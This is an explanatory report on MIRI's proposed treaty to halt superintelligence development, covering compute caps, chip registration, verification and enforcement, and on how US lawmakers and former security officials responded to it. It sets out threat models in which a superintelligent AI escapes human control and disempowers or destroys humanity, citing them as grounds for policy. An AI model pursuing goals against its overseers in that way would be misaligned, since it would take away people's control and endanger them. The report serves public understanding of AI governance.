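# How lawmakers and security officials responded to MIRI's call for an international treaty against superintelligence

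## What MIRI asks governments to agree to

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They want states to ban it by international agreement and verify one another's compliance, as the nuclear powers have done with missiles and warheads. MIRI has pressed for such an agreement since 2023, and in 2025 it published two texts setting out the terms it wants governments to accept.

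### The argument and the turn to governments

MIRI's argument that superintelligence threatens human extinction starts with how AI is made. Developers use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read a system's aims off those numbers or set a goal by hand, yet training produces systems that pursue goals with growing skill. If companies push such systems far beyond human ability, MIRI expects the goals to differ from what anyone intended. Such a system would have reason to disempower people to stop them from building a rival, or might destroy them as a side effect of using the world for something else, and nobody would get a second try. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

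Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that belief, and from about 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that their main research push had largely failed. In 2023 they placed policy and communications ahead of research. The policy work aimed to raise the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than they had expected. They still thought the policy effort very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because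 every other plan they knew of looked worse. One colleague disagreed in writing, arguing that MIRI's advantage lay in research and that substantial regulatory success within one to three years was too much to hope for.

### The treaty sketch and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI released a sketch of a treaty with it, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In the introduction, MIRI explains that members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete legislative proposals, and that its staff had more to say about measures that would address the core of the problem than about measures that could pass soon. The staff disclaimed any expertise in policy and called the text a starting point.

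Under the sketch, states would found an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member state would have a vote in the agency's conference. A council of fifteen states would run the agency and decide most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would each have a seat, and the member states would elect the other ten by region.

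In November 2025 four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how states could write, monitor and enforce a halt, published a fuller version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and precedents. The change from "treaty" to "agreement" was mostly rhetorical, but the institutions changed considerably. The sketch's council of fifteen became a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the central agency and sets standards and gathers information, while American and Chinese intelligence services do much of the checking. Britain would have a permanent seat under the sketch but no seat at the outset under the draft agreement, and Canada would lose its chance of an elected one. A politician in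 London or Ottawa who endorses "MIRI's treaty" might therefore mean either version.

MIRI asks for an agreement between states because it considers a national ban insufficient, however strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These rough estimates are based on the gaps between models in 2025, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the leading models are from superintelligence.

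A government could accept the proposal without sharing MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe. MIRI cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more once AI outperforms people at every task. Most respondents put it lower, but MIRI argues that governments don't tolerate anything close to a one-in-ten risk of mass death from nuclear plants, and that a halt would also give them time to deal with unemployment, misuse and unstable rivalry between states.

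### How the draft agreement would work

Under Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against development elsewhere. An AI counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that safely, anyone who trains an AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

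The limits apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. States would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

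These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a run at the 10²⁴ cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs and calls its cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build one. It set the cap below what the leading models of the day used, partly because it expected one or two years of further progress before any agreement took effect.

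To enforce a limit on training, states would need to know where the chips are. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, widely used AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find all larger clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work.

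The two numbers fit together, as a worked example shows. Take exactly 16 H100s, the largest cluster that an owner could keep off the register. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and roughly twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that do useful work half the time:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

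At that speed the cluster needs about 7.3 days to reach the reporting line of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴, so an unregistered owner would find the cap impractical to reach. But the cluster would pass the 10²³ limit on retraining an existing model in about 73 days. Detection alone will not prevent this. MIRI grants that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably, though intelligence services could probably find data centres of 10,000.

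Counting chips would also fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same assurance. Within three years, a single H100 would exceed the threshold. Article VIII would therefore require states to ban or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Where a topic is banned, so are funding, teaching and publishing on it.

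That article would probably give an American legislature the most trouble. MIRI's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. MIRI acknowledges that no court has settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the question was settled.

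Much of the rest of the agreement covers verification. Inspectors could follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site (Article VI) because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. At the site, inspectors would check what the chips were doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work (Article VII). They might also slow the connections between chips, since training needs far more traffic between them than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch it off. Research leaves fewer physical traces, so MIRI proposes interviewing scientists, monitoring where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. It estimates that the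 top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

A state that suspects cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. But the Executive Council must approve each such inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. For these two countries, which matter most, the arrangement relies on their spying on each other, which MIRI expects and the draft agreement protects.

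Article XII deals with violators, including states that never signed. A state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and refrain from seizing territory. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. MIRI cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way, and argues that written rules would therefore restrain them.

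The legal basis for using force is weaker than the precedents suggest. MIRI invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a state to strike first. Signatories also cannot sign away the rights of a country that stayed out. Read literally, the presumption about unauthorised training means that a secret training run costing a million dollars could justify an air strike, provided that milder measures had failed and the strike was proportionate.

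Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It would also risk exposing secrets to inspectors, an obvious reason for security objections, and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. A short halt might be enough if AI systems could soon do alignment research themselves. They doubt it, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust, and they want an agreement that can hold for decades.

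MIRI does not expect governments to sign its draft treaty as it stands. An appendix describes a possible route that starts with modest American and Chinese pledges, followed by hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification, before any binding limit. This gives cautious legislators more to support than MIRI's earlier sketch, which advised in a footnote against smaller first steps that let AI research continue.

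### What a legislature can do with the demand

In the United States, the president's representatives negotiate treaties, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify them. The House of Representatives has no vote at that stage. Presidents also make many international agreements without a two-thirds vote, on their own authority or with the backing of an ordinary law. Either way, an agreement on AI chips would need legislation, since most of the chips belong to private companies. Congress usually passes such legislation after ratification, and Scher and colleagues give two examples. It passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. They add that if the government took chips from their owners, the Constitution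 would require it to pay them.

Short of that, members of Congress have several options. A committee can hold a hearing to question witnesses in public, which puts arguments and reactions on the record but doesn't change the law. Members can also introduce a bill, which becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Members introduce thousands of bills in every two-year Congress and most die in committee, so a bill's introduction is mainly evidence of what its sponsors want. Congress can pass a law forbidding American companies to build superintelligence, which is the purpose of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored in 2026, but it can't impose the same ban on companies in China. To address those companies, Congress can include a statement in a bill that the United States seeks an international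 agreement. This lets Congress tell the president what it wants and gives diplomats something to cite, but it does not open negotiations. The statement has more force if Congress also orders reports or funds work on verification.

British parliamentarians have less leverage over treaties. Ministers negotiate and ratify them on behalf of the Crown. A 2010 law normally requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. The House of Lords can object but cannot block ratification. Neither house can make the government start talks. Members can call a debate, in which a minister must reply, and the reply often matters more than the speeches because it states the government's position. Any MP or peer outside the government can also introduce a private member's bill. Few of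 these bills become law without the government's help, and sponsors often use them to draw attention to a cause.

### Degrees of uptake

Politicians can respond to MIRI in many ways, so it helps to grade their responses by how far they go. The examples below are invented.

| Degree of uptake | What it involves | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | A legislator, official or aide hears the case in person | A senator's aide spends half an hour with two MIRI researchers and promises nothing |
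| Public mention | A politician speaks publicly of the danger, the book or MIRI without backing a remedy | An MP tells the Commons that superintelligence could end humanity and asks what the minister makes of it |
| Support for a ban | A politician wants their own country to forbid superintelligence | A congresswoman tells voters that no American company should build it |
| Support for an international agreement | A politician wants states to bind and check one another | A peer urges ministers to seek a halt, with inspections, that includes Washington and Beijing |
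| Wording in a bill or official position | The demand appears in a text with some formal standing | A Senate committee adds a clause making a verified international halt the policy of the United States |

The order is approximate. A senator might favour an international agreement but oppose a national ban because, as MIRI argues, a country that stops alone soon loses its lead. Another might introduce a bill with a strict national ban that doesn't involve other countries. Confusion is most common lower in the order, where a politician who calls superintelligence an extinction risk has expressed concern but may still conclude that the United States should build it first.

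### When to credit MIRI

MIRI is one of several groups that want to stop the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition, and ControlAI briefs legislators in several countries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technologies, organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, in which tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. Both groups are independent of MIRI. A legislator who calls for a ban may be responding to any of the three, or to none of them.

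The clearest evidence that a response is tied to MIRI is a politician naming the institute, its staff or its book. A bill or speech may also borrow MIRI's text. A register for clusters above 16 H100s, or a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, would be hard to explain otherwise, whereas a general call to ban superintelligence could have come from anywhere. Shared wording can mislead, though, because Scher and colleagues also borrowed from lawmakers, adapting their definition of AI from a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley on protecting whistleblowers. The campaigns overlap as well. The conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, published in July 2026, presents the draft agreement as one way to put the October 2025 Statement into practice, but a legislator who signed the Statement has not thereby endorsed the agreement's Article XII.

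The third kind of evidence is a documented meeting before the response. It is the weakest kind, because the same office may also have heard from ControlAI that week, or the legislator may have asked for the meeting after making up their mind. The evidence is stronger when the legislator afterwards says something new and specific that MIRI had argued for.

Some of MIRI's influence will go unrecorded by these standards, because its arguments can reach senators through other groups. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and MIRI has said it works closely with organisations that have more freedom to campaign.

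## First meetings in Washington, 2023 to summer 2025

Before its book came out, MIRI's best-documented contact with Congress was a closed Senate forum that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended on 6 December 2023. MIRI left little public record of meetings over the next eighteen months. Other groups worried about AI held hundreds of meetings in congressional offices, and their accounts give a better idea of how Congress might have received the treaty demand.

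### Bourgon at the Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of AI Insight Forums with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the eighth dealt with "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Bourgon was one of sixteen guests. Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a doomsday-scale catastrophe. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon recalled senators and their staff taking notes, and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023.

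The organisers asked each guest for up to five pages in advance. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, began with chess to argue that once researchers automate a task at all, machines soon pass the best humans at it. He expected the same of advancing science, manipulating people and planning how to gain power. He then argued that people would lose control of such systems. Humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with their survival. To avoid the same fate, he argued, people would need to solve alignment, and nobody was close after more than a decade of research. He thought the work might take generations. He also told the senators that the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential threat.

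Bourgon began with domestic policy, asking for a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce. The institute would be able to stop a project in a national-security emergency. On 30 October 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to report such results. In a footnote to the *Written statement*, Bourgon pointed out that the order did not clearly oblige them to run the tests, so a company could avoid reporting dangerous abilities by not testing for them.

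Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it on their territory until scientists agreed that it was safe. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips and the means of making them from non-members. Congress could prepare by setting up a chip registry, funding research into ways to check what computing clusters are being used for, and directing the executive branch to explore an alliance that would confine the most powerful AI hardware to a few monitored sites. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

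Bourgon's 2023 plan already contained much of the later treaty demand, including the chip registry, the monitored sites and the ban that lasts until scientists agree. The main difference is the treatment of China. Bourgon never named China, but his plan would have cut it off from advanced chips if it stayed outside the coalition. Under the draft agreement of November 2025, China would help run the system and hold a veto. The 2023 plan also had no computing limit, no restrictions on research and no provision for military force. Its licensing office would have let companies keep building ever larger models as long as officials found the risk acceptable.

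MIRI had already expressed a more drastic view in public. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under an international agreement that states would enforce. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and it prompted questions at a White House press briefing. Bourgon outlined for the senators what he thought the world would eventually need. He also suggested some "stepping stones" that Congress could put in place first, all of which a senator could have supported without supporting a halt.

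### MIRI's plan for reaching officials

In May 2024, MIRI wrote in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that it mainly wanted to persuade policymakers and their staff. Its next audience was the people they turn to for advice, particularly those with national security experience, who it hoped would be used to thinking carefully about risk. MIRI did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to.

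Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it declined. It reasoned that legislators make laws by trading concessions, and that such concessions would make a law against superintelligence useless. It thought legislators would hold out for a strong enough law only if they believed the alternative would kill them and their children, so MIRI would have to tell them that. It accepted that some offices might stop inviting it. MIRI also had a smaller request for governments that were not ready for a halt. It asked them to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal powers, monitoring and international arrangements that would let them stop dangerous AI development quickly if they later chose to.

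It is hard to establish how many officials MIRI met under this plan. In April 2024 the Technical Governance Team had two members, was recruiting more, and planned to advise policymakers, among other tasks. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 describes a year of hiring and training and mentions no meetings with officials. One reader complained that the update gave barely any details of what MIRI had done, and a staff member replied that much of the year's energy had gone into building up the new teams.

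The other evidence comes from Nate Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, in an online supplement to the 2025 book. Soares wrote that he had spoken to a variety of elected officials since mid-2023, and more often as time went on. Outsiders can't tell from this how many meetings there were or what the officials did afterwards.

### What other advocates heard

One of the fullest accounts of such meetings comes from a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit separate from MIRI, who met between 50 and 70 congressional staff members in May and June 2023. He described the meetings under a pen name in a published dialogue, Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few did. Many said they were worried and glad that somebody was working on the problem, but had no plans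 to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering legislation on AI. He counted roughly four people who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. He warned that congressional staff are polite to visitors as part of the job, so it is hard to tell whether a meeting went well.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with no tie to MIRI, went back to the same offices for almost two years. Unlike MIRI, it had a tax status that left it free to lobby. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 congressional meetings from its launch in June 2023 to the spring of 2025. The group wanted a law requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI models, and a small government office that could block the release of any model that had not passed a proper audit. Staff listened respectfully to this proposal and invited the group back to meet more senior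 colleagues. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of the bills passed. But talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research met "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

This is the most direct evidence of how Congress received the idea before MIRI's book, but it is limited. The Center for AI Policy did not campaign for a pause, so a ban can't have been the main subject of most of those 406 meetings, and Green-Lowe doesn't say how many of them it came up in. He was also appealing for donations when the Center had about a month's funding left, and had reason to show that his group had chosen the right policy. The Center later closed for lack of funds.

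His report is still plausible, because a congressional aide has several reasons to end such a conversation. Most offices want to back bills that might pass, and one of the questions Green-Lowe heard most often was what some other group thought of his proposal. A ban on superintelligence had almost no organised support. Aides also worried about losing to China, and Orpheus was asked about this even when he was proposing much less. Congress had never required AI developers to guard against catastrophe. It had spent much of the previous two years on two non-binding reports about AI. By Green-Lowe's account, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared in them only in footnotes dismissing the danger for lack of rigorous evidence. An aide who had read those reports would have seen a ban as a drastic response to a problem that Congress had just declined to recognise.

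MIRI also had no treaty text to hand over until September 2025. Staff repeatedly asked Orpheus whether he had a draft bill, and he concluded that visitors who bring one are taken more seriously.

Soares thinks the advocates were part of the problem. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that a future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this process could start in as little as three years. Soares argues that politicians notice when advocates hold something back, and then take them for confused or dishonest.

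People who disagree have told him that the official was probably saying what supporters wanted to hear. The dinner is one anecdote about an unnamed person, and an official who dines with people worried about AI is unlikely to be typical. But Orpheus reached a similar view from a much larger number of ordinary meetings. In those meetings he had usually mentioned loss of control as one danger in a longer list, and he said he would give it more weight if he held them again.

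Green-Lowe and Soares disagree less than they seem to. The dinner guests failed to describe the danger plainly, and Soares's evidence is that an official can respond well to a plain description. The blank stares, by contrast, were a response to a proposed remedy. An aide could accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still see no point in discussing a ban that had no sponsor, no text and no answer on China. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would protect people better than audits if states could enact and enforce one. His group also supported binding international agreements, but expected them to be easier to negotiate after the United States had regulated its own companies.

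Green-Lowe's audit bill also overlapped with MIRI's off-switch, since it would have made large data centres identify their customers and large chip wholesalers report their sales. He argued that without such records, a government that decided on a moratorium would need at least several months to find out whom to stop.

### The House China committee, June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition from China, held a hearing on AI titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). As the title shows, the committee had already decided that the United States must lead in AI. MIRI's book and its first treaty text came out almost three months later, so nothing said at the hearing was a response to either.

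Four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI systems acting outside human control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a film clip of humans fighting a rogue AI army and announced an AGI Safety Act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. His bill would require such systems to share human values and obey the laws that apply to humans, and he said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until "we know it is safe". MIRI wants states to stop anyone from building such systems. How much the two positions differ depends on whether anyone can meet Krishnamoorthi's test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025) that nobody knows how to make an AGI share human values, and concluded that if developers can't do it, they shouldn't build one.

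Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to MIRI's account of the danger. She asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with. If so, it would matter little which country built it first. Her time ran out before anyone could reply, and she asked for written answers.

Other members took the same warnings as a reason to go faster. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". A few sentences later he concluded that the United States had to win, and turned to the location of data centres. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, was the only member besides Tokuda to mention superintelligence by name. He expected whichever country reached it first to become the superpower of the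 century, and wanted the United States to pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Only one member asked for an international agreement. Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said that domestic rules would not be enough because "the concern is China", and called for "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit what adversaries might do with AI at the extremes. He was talking about autonomous weapons and civilian casualties, and he repeated that America had to win the race. A convention of that kind would regulate how states use AI without stopping them from developing superintelligence. When Moulton asked what the agreement should contain, Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, replied that "we are so far from that at this point", because nobody could tell how AI would develop.

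One witness, Mark Beall, went further than any member of the committee. Beall, a former Pentagon official who led government affairs at an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, said the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He said Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close, and that the two sides might discuss limits on superintelligence if they could find ways to verify compliance. Beall shared MIRI's concern with verification but did not ask for a halt.

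Journalists and advocates saw a change in Congress. *Washington is waking up to AGI* (2025), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Babby (2025), in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, advised anyone planning to brief policymakers to watch the whole recording. Mowshowitz was less encouraged, noting that most of the talk was about beating China. He also made a complaint similar to Soares's about the third witness, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who in his view kept retreating to lesser concerns when members gave him an opening. That week Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, which it soon dropped.

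Nobody at the hearing mentioned MIRI. Beall said that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. Bourgon had made the same contrast to the Senate in 2023, but the image is too general to trace to Bourgon. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group of which Beall is also president, has a better claim than MIRI to have influenced the discussion. It says that very few people in Congress were discussing superintelligence or loss of control at the start of 2025, and that more than 30 members have since done so in public without dismissing the subject. In a fundraising appeal, the institute takes substantial credit for this change. Its count includes any member who discussed these topics seriously, so it could include those who argued, as Torres did, that America should get to superintelligence first.

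## Former security officials respond, June 2025 to late 2026

In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI identified people with national-security experience as an audience worth persuading. In the spring of 2025 it began sending some of them advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and asking for endorsements. Several former officials agreed, and in October two more senior ones signed a separate call to prohibit superintelligence. Hardly any of them mentioned a treaty, while security writers who did doubted that states could agree on one, verify compliance or enforce it safely.

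### Endorsements of the book

Soares writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that MIRI approached about seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and another said they had no time, which Soares thought might have been a polite refusal. But few of the famous people MIRI wrote to without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

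Seven people are too few to show what a profession thinks. Even if MIRI had chosen them at random, five favourable answers out of seven would be consistent with a true share between about 29% and 96%, at 95% confidence. Staff said they had instead mostly picked people whose endorsement would help the book and whose opinions on AI they didn't know, and that they had expected some of the eventual endorsers to disagree with it. This makes the result more surprising, but people who dislike a book seldom provide a quote for its cover.

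The endorsements are better evidence of what former officials were willing to say in public. One of Soares's friends had helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and believed a slightly milder bill might have survived. The friend admitted that the endorsements did not fit their view of what policymakers in Washington would tolerate. It helped that the endorsers had left office. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that he had also discussed the book with serving members of Congress, executive-branch officials and their staff, many of whom declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private.

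MIRI later published statements from seven people with a security background. That is one more than Soares's count allows, so MIRI probably added to the list after June. The positions of the seven differ more than the word "endorsement" suggests.

Jon Wolfsthal was the only one of these former officials who both accepted the extinction argument and wanted governments to act together. He had been a special assistant to President Obama and the senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council. In the final version of his comment, printed in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "make a compelling case" that artificial general intelligence would almost certainly lead to human annihilation. He expected companies to keep pushing ahead unless governments around the world took "collective and effective action".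 Given his background in arms control, he may well have had an agreement in mind, but he mentioned neither a treaty nor a halt.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which worked to bring AI into every branch of the armed forces. He was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he acknowledged that he might be failing to imagine it. But he thought the book's "proposals for global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved serious consideration. If he meant the treaty, the book's main proposal, he was willing to have governments consider a halt while doubting the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. However, "guardrails" is a mild word for a ban, and he did not say he would support one.

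Fiona Hill and Emma Sky, whose statements appear in Soares's online supplement, repeated the book's warning but did not mention governments. Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect" and a plea to step back from self-annihilation. Sky, a former political adviser to the commanding general of American forces in Iraq, praised it as a call for caution that everyone who cares about the future should read. Both statements mostly describe the book's argument, so it is hard to tell how much of it Hill and Sky believed.

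R.P. Eddy, a counterterrorism specialist who served on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, called the book a warning and urged readers to "Demand the guardrails", but did not say what the guardrails should be. His original version began "I wish this wasn't real", which suggests he accepted the danger, but he also wrote that he would keep betting on humanity.

Suzanne Spaulding was the most noncommittal. As an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, she had run what is now the government's main cybersecurity agency. She wrote that the issue demands attention and that readers can find the book thought-provoking without agreeing with its predictions or prescriptions.

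The last of the seven, Brooke Taylor, runs the company Defending Our Country. Taylor said in a single sentence that an AI war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a view that doesn't require an opinion on superintelligence. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same of nuclear war in 1985.

At least six of the seven were responding to advance copies, months before MIRI published the draft agreement, which provides for military strikes. Their praise therefore isn't evidence that they support the agreement.

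### Signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and almost 65,000 people soon signed it. Two signatories had held higher security posts than anyone who endorsed MIRI's book. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Fortune (2025) mentioned Mullen alongside Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, to show how varied the signatories were.

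The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Wolfsthal and Mark Beall as signatories. The institute's website now dates it to March 2026. Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Department of Defense according to the Center for AI Safety, had testified at the House China committee's hearing in June. He had not asked for a halt then, so signing went further than his earlier position.

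The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It does not specify which governments should impose the prohibition, how they would check on one another, or what they would do to a country that refused, so a signatory might want a treaty or only an American law.

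Some signatories wanted less than the word "prohibition" implies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that it had no details on how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. The Center for AI Safety reported his criticism in its newsletter, along with a reply from the writer Scott Alexander and others that a show of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The reply is reasonable, but the missing details make it harder to gauge support for a treaty from the signatures. Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could sign without taking a position on inspections and enforcement, the parts he would know most about.

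Hardin quotes neither Mullen nor Rice, so their signatures show only that they supported a prohibition. Wolfsthal called AGI a common challenge for all of humanity and said nobody should release a technology as lethal as humanity until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Beall wrote that when researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen". Of these four, only Wolfsthal had endorsed MIRI's book, and nothing connects Mullen's or Rice's signature to MIRI.

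### The security case against a treaty

About a week after the book came out, Soares defended the treaty in a podcast interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Bateman, who had taken part in discussions of international rules for cyber operations, called the book one of the most important in years but questioned whether the treaty could work (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*).

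Bateman began with China. He described its political system as opaque and thought its leaders probably saw AI as a chance to get ahead. If they signed a treaty and then cheated, he argued, the United States would have stopped for nothing. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* records that Vice President J.D. Vance had expressed a similar fear when an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI. Soares replied that Chinese officials had signalled some openness to cooperation, though he granted that such statements proved little. He said that countries that sign a treaty can keep spying on each other, and that none of them gains by being the first to lose control of a superintelligence.

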